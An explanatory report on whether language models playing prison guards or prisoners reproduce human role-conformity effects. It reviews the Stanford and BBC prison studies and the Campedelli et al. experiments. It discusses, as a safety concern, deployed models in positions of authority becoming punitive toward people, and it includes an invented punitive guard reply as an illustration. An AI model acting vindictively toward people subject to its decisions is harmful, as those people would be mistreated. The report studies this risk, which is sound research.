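# Do large language models that play prison guards or prisoners reproduce human role-conformity effects?

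## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

Large language models are the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In 1971, psychologists at Stanford University randomly assigned college students to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison. Researchers have recently given language models the same roles to test whether the role alone makes a model's replies punitive or submissive, and whether the effect grows as guard and prisoner keep interacting. Punitive behaviour means threats, penalties, humiliation or the withdrawal of privileges by the party with power, and submissive behaviour means compliance, apology or giving up goals by the party without it.

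One reason to ask the question is safety. Companies have begun to hand whole jobs to models. Fortune (2026) reported that the software firm ServiceNow is deploying AI "specialists" that carry out business processes from start to finish without human intervention. Some jobs of this kind give models power over people. *Algorithmic Authority* (Westover, 2026) lists customer service agents that deny claims, moderators that remove posts and hiring systems that reject applicants. If a position of authority makes a model harsher, it could harm the people subject to its decisions.

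Other researchers want to use models as stand-ins for human participants, an appealing option when an experiment might hurt the people in it. Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, give models long backstories and compare their choices in social dilemma games with human studies. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes research that assigns roles to study social behaviour from systems that assign roles to get a task done.

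Very little evidence bears directly on the prison question. In *I Want to Break Free!*, Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024) studied language models playing guards and prisoners, and the paper has since passed peer review. Westover also ran such a study, but it is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

### What a model receives when it "plays a guard"

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ to wₙ are the context, which is all the text the model has to work from, and wₙ₊₁ is the next token. The software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the context and repeats until the reply is finished. A model plays a guard because text in the context gives it that role.

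A model gets its role mainly from the role prompt, the text that states which role it plays and in what setting. Developers usually put this text in the system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the conversation. Even a single sentence makes a difference, according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models. In the study by Campedelli and colleagues, the guard's prompt opens with "You are a guard in a prison environment" and adds that the guard will deal with one prisoner during the shift. It then describes the prison's spaces in a general sentence, sets rules for the conversation (speak in the first person, address only the other party, do not narrate), and gives the guard the goal of keeping control and avoiding rebellion and insubordination. The prisoner's prompt mirrors the guard's, except that the prisoner's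 goal is to get either an extra hour in the yard or the guard's help in escaping.

Some experiments add a persona, a description of character or traits on top of the role. Campedelli and colleagues use a line or two, telling the abusive guard to be "merciless, tough" and the respectful one to be humane and law-abiding. Westover uses a longer profile with an age, a background and scores for five personality traits and for authoritarianism. An experimenter can also leave the persona blank. This version matters most here, because when a guard with a cruel persona acts cruelly, either the role or the persona could be the cause.

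A person who has spent three days as a guard remembers them, but a model, as developers ordinarily use it, keeps nothing between replies. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the technical instructions for sending text to Claude, describes the service as stateless by default, meaning that the developer sends the full conversation with each request and the model rereads it before replying. When two models talk, the experimenter's software keeps the transcript and passes each new line to the other model.

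The model itself does not change between the first count of the prisoners and the thirtieth, so if its replies become harsher, the cause must be the accumulated text or the randomness of sampling. Anthropic's instructions allow a developer to write the model's earlier turns by hand, so a guard's first real reply can follow a record of cruelty or kindness that the model never produced. On recent Claude models, a developer can also insert a new system instruction partway through the conversation, with the same authority as the opening one. A guard that turns harsh after such an insertion may simply be following the new instruction.

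Shanahan and colleagues caution against taking the word "role" to mean a single character chosen in advance, as it would for an actor. On their account, a language model maintains a range of characters that fit the text so far, and the range narrows as the conversation goes on. If a model playing twenty questions is asked to think of an object, and its final answer is then generated several times, it will sometimes name different objects, each consistent with its earlier answers. Similarly, one role prompt yields many possible guards, some gentler than others, and a single conversation samples one of them. They also point out that later conversation can override the brief description at the start, so the part itself may shift as the transcript grows.

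### Role conformity and what resembles it

In its account of the Stanford study, the science-video publisher JoVE defines a role as a set of expectations about how people in a social position should behave. Role conformity is a change in behaviour towards what people think an assigned role requires, caused by the assignment itself rather than by specific instructions. Three other things can produce the same text as role conformity.

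Role conformity is most easily confused with obedience to an explicit instruction. Psychologists separate obedience, a response to a direct request from an authority, from conformity, in which the decisions of others influence someone; *Neural Basis of Two Kinds of Social Influence* makes this distinction. It is harder to apply to a model, because a role prompt is itself a kind of instruction, and Westover's system prompt adds an order to "Stay in character". A workable test is whether a kind guard and a cruel guard could both satisfy the prompt. "You are a guard" passes, so any tendency towards cruelty must come from something other than that instruction, whereas "Be merciless" fails because a kind guard could not follow it. The goal of keeping control and avoiding insubordination is a borderline case, since it names no punishment but gives the model a reason to treat a slow prisoner as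 a threat.

A model may also be reproducing a story from its training text. Shanahan and colleagues describe that text as a stock of archetypes and plots that a model draws on when it continues a conversation; given the right opening, it will play the rejected lover or the rogue computer of science fiction. The Stanford study is also a well-known story, and models have very likely trained on accounts of it. Some of the conversations run by Campedelli and colleagues open with a statement that the researchers aim to replicate it. A model whose replies draw on knowledge of that particular experiment can produce abusive guards because the story includes them. This differs only in degree from following a general sense of what guards do, which also comes from text. Still, a tendency that appears only when the scene resembles Stanford would tell us little about how a model behaves in other roles,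 such as handling insurance claims.

Conformity to a majority is easier to set aside. This is what psychologists most often mean by "conformity", following Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, which tested whether people would go along with a group's plainly wrong answers. A single guard facing a single prisoner has no majority to follow. But if two of the three guards on a shift are harsh, the third may become harsh to match them rather than because of the guard role.

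Researchers also dispute whether role conformity explains what people do. Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity*, argue that tyranny does not come from blind conformity to rules and roles and may instead involve identification with authorities who present vicious acts as virtuous. The term is therefore safest as a name for the effect an experiment looks for, without implying a theory of why the effect occurs.

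### One count, three replies

An invented scene shows how the possible replies differ. On the third morning, the guard orders everyone to stand by the cell doors for a count. One prisoner stays on his bunk for several seconds, then gets up and mutters that he hardly slept. The context up to this point is the same in every run.

In one run the guard answers, "Morning. By the door, please, so I can finish. If you're not sleeping, tell me about it after the count." This is mild because the guard enforces the rule without taking anything from the prisoner.

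In another run, the same model replies, "When I say stand, you stand. No yard for you today, and the others can thank you for the second count we're about to do." This reply is punitive in three ways, with a penalty, a withdrawn privilege and an attempt to turn the rest of the block against one man. If the prisoner, also played by a model, apologises and doesn't make his planned request for a second blanket, his response is submissive.

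In a third run, the model's reply is "I'm an AI and I'd rather not continue this scene, but I can explain how prison counts work." The model has stepped out of character, which it could also have done by describing the corridor like a novelist or by writing the prisoner's lines along with its own. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models (2026)*, a survey of such systems, treats broken character as a common failure in conversations of many turns. Researchers call a gradual loss of character over a long conversation persona drift.

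Some replies are harder to classify. "Stand up. Now." is curt, but giving orders at a count is part of a guard's job, and this one carries no threat or penalty. Counting the out-of-character reply as mild makes the model look like a gentle guard when it declined to play a guard. Excluding that reply leaves only the conversations in which the model went along with the part. Either choice can change the result. Because the model's replies are partly random, the punitive one shows only that this model can produce such a reply in this scene. Drawing any further conclusion requires many runs and something to compare them with.

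### Four claims that can come apart

The question "Do models reproduce role-conformity effects?" combines four claims, and a study can support one of them while leaving the others open or even providing evidence against them.

The weakest claim is that models behave differently as guards than as prisoners. It gains support if, over many runs, the same models give more punitive replies as guards and more submissive replies as prisoners. Heavily overlapping scores would count against it. That result would be surprising, because only guards can impose penalties such as cancelling yard time, so a scale that counts penalties will separate the roles even if the guard is as decent as the job allows. A difference between either role and a neutral one, played by the same model, is more informative. Researchers can call either kind of difference a role effect, provided they say which comparison they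 made.

The next claim is that the role, and not some other wording, causes the difference. A difference that remains when the prompts are identical except for the role, with no cruel persona and no goal that invites force, supports this claim. The evidence would count against it if the difference disappeared when the experimenter deleted "maintain control", or if it was just as strong when a neutral title replaced "guard" and the other instructions stayed the same. Role conformity depends on this claim, which presupposes that there is a difference to explain.

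Escalation is a rise in punitive or submissive behaviour over successive interactions, beyond what changes in the situation explain. For example, a guard escalates if the prisoner is slow to stand in exactly the same way on day two and day twelve, and the guard's reply is reliably harsher on day twelve. Flat or falling harshness would count against escalation, as would a rise that disappears once the prisoner's provocations stay constant. Persistence, the tendency of a high score to follow a high score, is easy to mistake for escalation. A guard that stays equally harsh for a fortnight is persistent but has not escalated. There is reason to expect some persistence, because a model rereads its own earlier replies.

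The strongest claim is that the effect in models resembles the human effect in size, timing and causes. Testing it requires putting people and models through the same scenes and scoring them the same way. The claim would gain support if the two effects were similar in size, developed over a similar period, and responded alike when the experimenter changed one element, such as an instruction to be tough. A large mismatch in size or timing would count against it. So would effects of similar size that depended on different elements, for instance if the model effect vanished when the scene no longer resembled the 1971 Stanford prison experiment but the human effect did not. A model need not be cruel to resemble people. If people given only the role mostly remain civil, a model guard that remains civil resembles them more closely than one that turns brutal when given the same role. The brutal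 model would match only the popular story of the Stanford experiment.

Which of these claims matters depends on why someone is asking. A company about to let a model decide on refunds needs to know about difference, cause and escalation. It can largely ignore the human comparison, because vindictive refund decisions are a problem whether or not a person in the same role would make them. Campedelli and colleagues take roughly this position and treat replicating human dynamics as outside the scope of their work. A psychologist who hopes to use models in place of students needs the human comparison to hold, however strong the results on the other three claims.

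## What human prison simulations found and why guards behaved as they did

The Stanford prison study is the human benchmark most readers will think of for models playing guards or prisoners, but it is weaker than its fame suggests. The researchers watched a single mock prison for six days and pressed the guards to be tough. Guards in a later mock prison behaved quite differently.

### One prison, six days

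Philip Zimbardo, a psychologist at Stanford, ran the study in August 1971 with two graduate students, Craig Haney and Curtis Banks. *Interpersonal Dynamics in a Simulated Prison*, their main report from 1973, describes how they advertised in a newspaper for men to join a psychological study of "prison life" at $15 a day. Seventy-five men replied, and the researchers used questionnaires and interviews to choose the 24 they judged most stable, most mature and least involved in antisocial behaviour. Nearly all were white, middle-class college students, and none knew each other beforehand. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to be guards and half to be prisoners.

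The researchers never called on two stand-by prisoners, and a stand-by guard withdrew just before the start, which leaves ten prisoners and eleven guards in the analysis. (Haney and his co-authors also put the number of participants at 22, although these figures add up to 21.) Nine prisoners at a time lived round the clock in three cells in the basement of the psychology building. The guards worked eight-hour shifts in groups of three and then went home. The researchers had planned to run the simulation for two weeks but stopped it after six days.

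The researchers asked the guards to keep "the reasonable degree of order" that the prison needed to function, and forbade physical violence. The researchers said they left the rest up to the guards. They told the prisoners only that they would have little privacy and would lose some of their civil rights. Most guards believed that the study was about the prisoners.

Participants were given much more than the title of guard or prisoner. Police officers from Palo Alto arrested the prisoners at home without warning, then searched and fingerprinted them. At the mock prison, the staff stripped each man and gave him a numbered smock to wear without underwear, a chain for one ankle and a cap made from a nylon stocking. Guards wore khaki uniforms and reflecting sunglasses and carried whistles and batons. Haney, Banks and Zimbardo designed the prisoners' clothing to humiliate the men as well as to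 make them anonymous, as they explain in *A Study of Prisoners and Guards in a Simulated Prison* (1973), a shorter account for the US Navy.

The design compared guards only with prisoners. No third group had a neutral role, and no guards worked without the uniform or the briefing. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups differed much at the start, so something in the guards' situation made them act differently from the prisoners. The design can't show whether the cause was the role, the sunglasses, the instructions or the other guards on the shift.

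### What the researchers counted

Concealed equipment recorded about 12 hours of video and more than 30 hours of audio. Two judges who had not worked on the study then scored 25 incidents from the videotapes for nine kinds of behaviour. These are the counts that bear most directly on punitive and submissive behaviour:

| Behaviour on the videotapes | Incidents | By guards | By prisoners |
|---|---|---|---|
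| Insults | 67 | 61 | 6 |
| Threats | 32 | 27 | 5 |
| Use of an object, such as a baton or whistle | 29 | 23 | 6 |
| Physical resistance | 34 | 2 | 32 |
| Physical help | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Commands | no total published | all | none |

The direction of these differences is not in doubt, but the significance tests overstate how certain they are. For insults, Haney and colleagues report Z = 6.72. One gets this value by assuming that the 67 insults were independent and that each was equally likely to come from a guard or a prisoner, when 61 came from guards ((61 − 33.5) / √(67 × 0.25) = 6.72). But the insults were not independent, since one loud guard could have supplied a large share of them and the other guards on his shift could hear him. The researchers also acknowledge that they filmed mostly when something dramatic was happening, so the tapes probably overstate how often such things happened,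 and that over the week they became more involved and less objective than they should have been.

The guards' behavior varied by shift. Those on the evening shift gave 9.30 commands per unit of time, against 4.04 for the other two shifts. They also insulted prisoners more than twice as often (5.17 against 2.29), although this difference was not statistically significant. All the guards had the same role and uniform, so the role cannot explain why one shift was harsher than the others.

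The evidence that the guards' harassment escalated is limited. Three times a day the guards lined up the prisoners for a count, which took about ten minutes at first and sometimes several hours later on. To test whether harassment grew, the researchers compared two of the first counts with two of the last. Insults rose from close to zero to 5.70 per unit of time, and impersonal forms of address, such as a prison number, rose from zero to 5.40. These increases are large, but they rest on only four counts. With two counts in each group, a t statistic must exceed 4.30 to be significant at the conventional 5 per cent level, and neither increase reached that threshold (t = 3.16 and 3.65).

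Haney and his co-authors add that the guards' aggression rose daily even after most prisoners had stopped resisting. If so, this would be escalation in the strict sense, because the prisoners were provoking the guards less, but they publish no day-by-day figures. A model study could easily produce better evidence of escalation than the human study, because researchers can measure the guards' aggression over many runs with an identical prisoner.

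### The guards who were not harsh

Haney and his co-authors judged that at least a third of the eleven guards (about four men) became far more aggressive and dehumanizing than the researchers would have expected in a simulation. They described some of the others as tough but fair and a few as passive and rarely coercive, but did not say how many were of each type. One guard was upset by the prisoners' suffering and said afterwards that he had thought of asking to become a prisoner himself.

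None of the milder guards stopped a harsher one. The most hostile man on each shift took over giving orders and choosing punishments, and other guards copied him. This complicates any comparison with a language model playing a guard alone, because the human guards' behavior mixed conformity to a role with conformity to colleagues.

The prisoners began the week in disbelief, then rebelled by force, and then elected a grievance committee to negotiate. When the committee achieved little, their solidarity broke down, and some prisoners became so obedient that they sided with the guards against a man who was refusing to eat. Five of the ten prisoners left early. Four of them showed severe depression, crying, rage and anxiety, in some cases as early as the second day, and the fifth developed a rash that the researchers considered psychosomatic.

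Some prisoners' behavior at a parole hearing after four days is hard to explain as play-acting for money. Three of five prisoners said they would give up all their pay to be released. When Zimbardo told them the staff would have to discuss it, each man walked quietly back to his cell, although he could have quit.

Critics who have since studied the archive report that many prisoners resisted until the end, so "the prisoners became submissive" is too simple a summary. Early release was a third outcome, which a study will miss if it scores only the people who remain. The prisoners who stayed averaged 7.78 on a questionnaire measuring authoritarian attitudes, compared with 3.20 for those who left early, and scores correlated at about 0.90 with length of stay. That correlation is very rough because it comes from only ten men, but it casts some doubt on the researchers' claim that personality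 explained almost none of what happened.

### The briefing, the warden and Guard 7

Haney and his co-authors concluded that by the end of the week the guards' aggression was simply a "natural" consequence of wearing the uniform and asserting the power of the role. That conclusion depends on whether the guards worked out for themselves how to behave.

Thibault Le Texier, a French historian of science, searched the archive of the Stanford prison experiment and found a good deal of evidence that the guards had not acted on their own initiative. He published a book in 2018 and a journal article in 2019. *The infamous Stanford prison experiment was flawed* (Perry, 2025) covers the book's English translation and reports its finding that the researchers coached the guards to dehumanize the prisoners. *Rethinking the Nature of Cruelty* (Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel, 2019) combined Le Texier's findings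 with a close analysis of one recording from the archive.

The coaching began the day before the prisoners arrived. Zimbardo told the guards that they could create boredom, some degree of fear and a sense that the prisoners' lives were under arbitrary control. He called the guards and researchers "we" and the prisoners "they". David Jaffe, an undergraduate who played the prison's warden, then led a session of five or six hours, only part of which survives on tape. He told the guards to order prisoners around and never make requests. When one guard said he was worried that "some of these sadisms" might cause problems, Jaffe answered that a student health centre was close by if anyone needed it.

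Jaffe had run a mock prison before. Retraction Watch's guest post *Should Zimbardo's Stanford Prison Experiment be retracted?* describes how he and two classmates set it up in their dormitory as a course assignment, with a script for the day and a list of rules. Le Texier compared the two sets of rules and found that 11 of the 17 at Stanford were copies and most of the rest were adaptations. Haney and his co-authors disclosed that the warden had helped to write the rules, but not that most of the rules existed before the guards arrived.

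The guards continued to receive direction during the week. One guard wrote afterwards that Zimbardo or the warden had told him to take a hard line on Wednesday after a lenient Tuesday. Another credited the warden with "very good sado-creative ideas", such as blowing whistles outside the cells at night. A third recalled that the guards would step up the harassment, that nobody told him he shouldn't, and that Zimbardo, who was in charge, did not stop him. One man dropped out after the orientation because he expected too much harassment. He may be the stand-by guard whose withdrawal the original report mentions without explaining.

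Haslam and colleagues analyse a recording of a meeting early in the study between the warden and a guard they call Guard 7. The warden begins by saying that Guard 7 has not been joining in and that the researchers need every guard to be "what we call a tough Guard". Guard 7 replies that he is not very tough and that, left to himself, he would let things cool off. The warden then argues that the experiment will fall apart if the guards do, that its results could help to reform American prisons, and that he and Guard 7 both dislike those prisons. Haslam and colleagues count 57 uses of "we", "us" or "our" by the warden, about one every 30 words. When the warden asks him to act like a stereotypical guard, Guard 7 objects that he has met plenty of police officers and they behave in all sorts of ways.

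Guard 7 never became cruel, so the recording shows that at least one guard did not slip into the role and that the staff tried to push him into it. It can't show that such pressure made other guards cruel. Haslam and his co-authors write that, with so few participants and no control group, nobody can rule out that these guards would have been cruel anyway. Guard 7 did recall feeling poorly placed to challenge harsher guards once the researchers had made toughness the norm, which is indirect evidence that the pressure mattered.

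### What Zimbardo and Haney answered

Zimbardo and Haney replied in 2020 in *American Psychologist*, which had published both critical articles. They maintained that the study demonstrates the power of dehumanizing environments. Le Texier wrote a rejoinder, but the journal's editors rejected it, partly because they thought it added too little. Le Texier then released it as a preprint, *The SPE Remains Debunked* (2020).

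Haney's own case rests largely on what he later saw in real prisons. Haney (2018) writes that he has repeatedly watched the study's basic lessons play out there, although not always and not in exactly the same way. His experience deserves some weight, but it can't separate the effect of the job from the kind of person who takes it, which is the reason the original report gives for building a mock prison.

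The best evidence for their side is in that report. According to interviews and questionnaires after the study, some guards harassed prisoners more when alone with them and out of range of the recording equipment. One guard kept a man in solitary confinement past the limit the guards themselves had set, and tried to hide this from the researchers, whom he considered too soft. A guard who was only trying to please the researchers would have had no reason to hide it.

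Haslam and colleagues can explain part of this. They agree that the guards improvised, and argue that people who have taken up a leader's cause will go beyond their instructions to advance it. This explains inventive cruelty better than it explains cruelty that a guard hid from the leaders, unless by then he was loyal to the other guards. These few incidents, mostly known from later accounts, don't settle the question, but they make it hard to believe that every harsh act was a performance for the experimenters.

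The two camps agree on more than their exchange of articles suggests. In a joint statement that Haslam and Reicher also signed, Zimbardo, Haney and colleagues (2018) called both the Stanford study and the BBC prison study valid. Neither camp denies that some guards were cruel, but they disagree about why.

### Other prisons and other evidence

The BBC study is the best-known attempt to run a mock prison again. Reicher and Haslam (2006) randomly divided men into guards and prisoners in a purpose-built prison and filmed them for television. Like Zimbardo, they prohibited violence, but they gave the guards no direct instructions about how to behave. The guards showed no inclination to treat the prisoners cruelly. They never came to identify with their role as a group and were reluctant to use their power, and the prisoners eventually overcame them. Haslam and Van Bavel, in *Time to change the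 story*, a letter defending the critical view, stress the participants' reluctance to adopt their assigned roles at all.

After the guards' regime collapsed in the BBC study, the participants tried to run the prison as equals. When that failed, some of them moved to impose a harsh new regime. Reicher and Haslam see this as evidence that tyranny can grow out of the failure of groups. The key finding for this report is that random assignment to the guard role did not make the guards tyrants.

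The BBC participants may have behaved better than they otherwise would because they were on television. They may also have heard of the Stanford study and resolved not to repeat it. The two prisons differed in too many ways to attribute the difference in the guards' behavior to coaching alone. But one good counterexample is enough to refute the strong claim that the role is sufficient on its own, and the BBC guards come close to being one.

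A 1979 Australian study comes closer to isolating the cause because, unlike the Stanford study, it compared different prison regimes. S. H. Lovibond, Mithiran and W. G. Adams ran three experimental regimes with non-convict volunteers, varying how far each treated prisoners as individuals and let them take part in decisions. According to a summary by Haslam and colleagues, the researchers told the guards to take an authoritarian, a democratic or a participatory approach, and only the authoritarian instructions produced behaviour like that at Stanford. All three regimes had guards, so the differences among them must come from something other than the role itself. However, each regime combined rules, training and routines, and the comparison does not show which of these caused the differences.

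Other researchers have tested parts of the Stanford procedure without building a prison. In 1975, Ali Banuazizi and Siamak Movahedi described the procedure to students and asked what they thought the study was testing and how the guards would behave. Most guessed the hypothesis and expected the guards to be oppressive. The psychologist Jared Bartels later showed new participants the script of the Stanford guard briefing. Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Stanford Prison Experiment*, which sides with the critics, reports that these participants expected Zimbardo to be hostile and oppressive and assumed that he wanted the same from them as guards. Both studies measured expectations, and a person can recognise what an experimenter wants and still decline to do it, as Guard 7 did.

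The advertisement may also have attracted an unusual group. In 2007, Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland recruited students with two nearly identical advertisements, one for a psychological study "of prison life" and one without those words. Those who answered the prison version scored higher on aggressiveness, authoritarianism, narcissism and social dominance, among other traits, and lower on empathy and altruism. Nobody in this study worked as a guard, so it doesn't show how such volunteers would use power.

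Random assignment does not solve this problem in the Stanford study. It makes guards and prisoners similar to each other, but both groups could still differ from people in general. Haney and his co-authors screened volunteers for instability and antisocial behaviour, and the participants' average scores on the main personality test were within the normal range. The participants also filled in scales for authoritarianism and manipulativeness the day before the study, but the researchers did not add up those scores until it was over, so they can't have used them to exclude anyone.

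### Four explanations, and what each implies for a model

These studies support four explanations of the guards' behaviour. Each implies a different prediction about how a model will behave when its prompt says it is a guard but includes no persona, no instruction to be tough and no goal that invites force. No research team has put forward the predictions below in this form, but they seem to follow from applying the human explanations to models.

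On the role-conformity account, people know what guards are like before they take on the role. Zimbardo wrote in 2004 that the participants' earlier learning about prisons was their only source of guidance. Language models have something similar, because they were trained on a great deal of text about prisons. If the account holds for them, the guard role alone should make a model more punitive than a neutral role in the same prison would, and the difference should persist in prisons that look nothing like Stanford's. The Stanford researchers believed that the guards' aggression no longer depended on resistance, so the model should also become harsher over time towards a prisoner who does everything he is told. A model guard that stays civil would count against this account, unless its developers had trained it to be so polite that no role could affect its behaviour.

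Demand characteristics are cues from which participants can infer what the experimenter expects to find. Haney and colleagues conceded that such cues "obviously exerted some directing influence" at Stanford. If they also explain a model's harshness, the model should be much harsher when the prompt mentions an experiment, numbered smocks or mirrored sunglasses than when it gives the same powers to the night supervisor of a quarantine ward. Leaving out the coaching would not be enough to remove the effect, because a few details may lead a model to reproduce the Stanford story from its training data. Some of Campedelli and colleagues' conversations open with a statement about replicating Stanford, which is a very strong cue.

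These two explanations are difficult to tell apart in people, and even more so in models. The word "guard" both names the role and gives a hint about what the experimenter wants. It helps to keep the same powers but change the setting, for example to a quarantine. But if the effect disappears, a defender of role conformity can reply that a quarantine supervisor is a different role with milder expectations. Making progress would require several settings and an independent measure of how harsh people expect each role to be.

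Self-selection has no exact counterpart in model studies, because models don't volunteer. The closest equivalent is the researcher's choice of model and persona. If the Stanford guards were harsh because of who they were, and the same is true of models, then a prompt that only assigns the guard role should have little effect, and harshness should depend mostly on which model is used. A model that is curt and threatening as a guard should also tend to be curt and threatening as a librarian. Selection can also enter a model study unnoticed when a researcher discards the conversations in which the model refused to play the guard.

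Haslam and his co-authors favour the last explanation, which they call identity leadership. A leader persuades followers that they all belong to the same group, that the group's cause is good and that harsh treatment is necessary to advance it. The warden tried all of this with Guard 7. If this explanation applies to language models, a model given only the role of guard should be fairly mild, and should become harsh once the prompt supplies a shared and worthy cause. Appealing to a cause should also make the model harsher than giving it an order would. Haslam and his co-authors cite similar evidence from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people identified more with the experimenter when he appealed to the needs of the experiment than when he simply ordered them to go on.

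A researcher could test that prediction by giving one model guard a plain order to be tough and another the same order with the warden's reasons attached. A clear difference would match the prediction, but it would not show that the reasons had changed whom the model identifies with, which is how they are supposed to work in a person. They might work only because a prompt with more text in favour of toughness makes tough replies more probable.

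In the simplest version of the experiment, self-selection and identity leadership both predict a mild guard, and so do demand characteristics if the prompt gives few cues. Mild results therefore count against strong role conformity without favouring any one of its rivals. Harsh results are more informative, provided that the prompt is bare and the setting does not resemble Stanford, because only role conformity clearly predicts them under those conditions.

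### Which human findings can serve as a benchmark

The firmest finding is that assigning people to be guards does not reliably make them cruel. The BBC guards did not become cruel, and by the original researchers' description, many of the Stanford guards did not either, even with a warden urging them on. A model that becomes abusive in most runs after reading only "You are a guard" would therefore be harsher than people were in either study, so it would not be reproducing human behavior.

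The evidence is also reasonably firm that the instructions and the regime affect behaviour. Lovibond and his co-authors varied them and saw behaviour change, and the Stanford archive contains plenty of evidence of pressure on guards to be tough. A model that is mild with a bare prompt and harsh when the prompt coaches it to be tough would show a change in the same direction. Anyone relying on the size of the difference would first need both the original Lovibond paper and an independent replication.

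The Stanford counts describe one prison whose guards were coached. They are a fair comparison for a model whose prompt includes the orientation, the uniforms and the urging to be tough, but not for a model given only the role. Even with the fuller prompt, the model's behavior should be compared with the Stanford pattern (guards insult and threaten, prisoners resist and then withdraw) rather than the counts. The counts come from selected footage of eleven guards who influenced one another, so statistically they are closer to one observation than to eleven.

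The human studies lack the two estimates that would be most useful for comparison with models. Neither the Stanford nor the BBC study compared uncoached guards with people in a neutral role in the same setting, so there is no good human estimate of the role's effect on its own. There is also no reliable human rate of escalation. The Stanford measurements of it consist of four line-ups and a statement without figures, although many accounts treat the guards' growing cruelty as the study's central lesson. A researcher who finds that a model guard grows harsher from day to day can say that this resembles the Stanford story, but cannot yet say whether it happens faster or slower than in people.

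## Experiments in which a model guard talks to a model prisoner

Campedelli and colleagues had a language model write both sides of a conversation between a guard and a prisoner, with a separate prompt for each role. The first version of the paper, from October 2024, covers five models and 2,000 conversations. The final version, published in 2025 in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, adds OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and brings the total to 2,400 conversations. Some of the main numbers changed between the two versions.

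### One guard, one prisoner, nineteen messages

The guard speaks first and last, sending ten messages to the prisoner's nine. Campedelli and colleagues' publicly available software, zAImbardo, can also run several guards and prisoners together, or spread the interaction over several days by giving the agents summaries of what has happened so far. The experiment used neither feature, so each run is a single conversation between one guard and one prisoner.

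The two agents' prompts share a description of the prison, rules for conversation and up to two optional passages. In one, the researchers say they aim to replicate the Stanford experiment and will shut it down if the agents fall below minimum standards of decency. The other is a warning that the conversation might become toxic or abusive. Each prompt also has a section, hidden from the other agent, that gives the agent's role, persona and goal.

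The guard's persona is abusive, respectful or blank, and the prisoner's is rebellious, peaceful or blank. The rebellious prisoner is supposed to be strategic and to rebel if the guard ignores his needs. The peaceful prisoner is supposed to be obedient but to become strategic if his needs are ignored, so the two personas differ less than their names suggest. The guard's goal is always the same, while the prisoner's is either yard time or escape.

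The researchers ran five of the nine possible pairings of guard and prisoner personas. They paired both the abusive and the respectful guard with both the rebellious and the peaceful prisoner, and a blank guard with a blank prisoner. They tested each pairing with each of two goals, and with each of two optional passages present or absent, which gave 40 scenarios per model. They ran each scenario ten times, for 400 conversations per model.

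### Conversations that fell apart

Campedelli and colleagues treated a conversation as failed if an agent spoke out of turn or took over the other's part, which they call role switching. Failure rates in the 2024 version vary widely between models. The shares in the last three columns below exclude failed conversations.

| Model | Failed | Yard time granted | Escape granted | Escape never requested |
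|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-r | 1.5% | 50.5% | 5% | 68.1% |
| Llama3 | 13.25% | 65.3% | 3.4% | 90.9% |
| Orca2 | 37% | 23% | 6.5% | 47.9% |
| Mixtral | 72.75% | excluded | excluded | excluded |
| Mistral2 | 90.5% | excluded | excluded | excluded |

The researchers dropped Mixtral and Mistral2. The final version covers four models with 400 conversations each, for a total of 1,600. Some of these are unusable. In the 2024 version, 207 of the 1,200 conversations from the three remaining models failed, and the toxicity analysis uses the other 993. A February 2026 summary of the final version by Campedelli and colleagues' institute groups GPT-4.1 with the models that mostly kept to their roles, but doesn't give it a separate failure rate.

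In one failed Mistral2 conversation, the guard's opening message is a complete short story in which the guard orders the prisoner to scrub his cell and calls him a "little worm", the prisoner grumbles, and the guard returns to inspect the work and grudgingly approves. By the guard's second message, the prisoner has served his sentence and is thanking the guard for everything. The model was writing both parts from the start, so nothing drifted in this conversation, although Campedelli and colleagues connect such failures with persona drift. A failed Mixtral conversation is closer to drift, since the guard keeps to its own lines for two turns and starts adding the prisoner's in the third.

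Discarding these conversations may bias the results, though it is reasonable because a guard can't be scored when it also plays the prisoner. The guard in the Mistral2 story was plainly abusive, but the analysis excludes it. The 2024 version breaks failures down by model and by the prisoner's goal (the goal made little difference), but not by persona. If conversations with abusive guards failed more often than those with respectful guards, the remaining conversations would give a skewed picture of both.

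Better models still sometimes abandon their assigned roles. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models negotiate hotel bookings, car sales and supply contracts. Sometimes an agent gave up its role and began to talk like its partner, for instance when a customer started selling the hotel's package. This happened in 5 to 70 per cent of conversations, depending on the model and domain, and typically after seven or more turns. Models that reason at length before answering abandoned their roles only slightly less often than the rest (32.8 per cent against 37.7). GPT-4.1 kept to its role moderately well.

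The customer slipped out of role more often, although 93 per cent of all conversations ended in a completed deal. A prisoner, like the customer, has to ask for something. If the model playing the prisoner started to sound like the guard and agreed that rules must be followed, it would have lost the prisoner's role altogether. But an annotator looking for swapped speaking parts might well mark the conversation as valid, and anyone scoring submission would probably count the agreement as submission.

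### What the prisoners asked for and got

In the 2024 version, two annotators read each of the 1,200 conversations from the three remaining models and decided whether the prisoner got what he wanted. They disagreed in 18.5 to 31.7 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and a third researcher settled those cases. The standard for success was generous, since a guard who promised to raise the matter with a supervisor counted as persuaded.

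Yard time was far easier to get than escape, and most of the prisoners who got it did so within their first three messages. With Llama3 and Command-r, though, most prisoners whose goal was to escape never mentioned it. Campedelli and colleagues suggest that the models implicitly recognised how unlikely they were to succeed. The table gives some reason to doubt this for Llama3. Only about 16 of its 177 valid escape conversations contain a request, but the guard gave in to six of them. The request was therefore not hopeless, although 16 is a small number and those prisoners may have asked at promising moments.

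The prisoners' silence might reflect role conformity, since giving up a goal is one sign of submissive behaviour. It might equally reflect training that discourages models from asking for help with a crime. Giving the same goal to a character who is not a prisoner, such as a visitor who wants to slip out through a staff door, would help to separate the two explanations.

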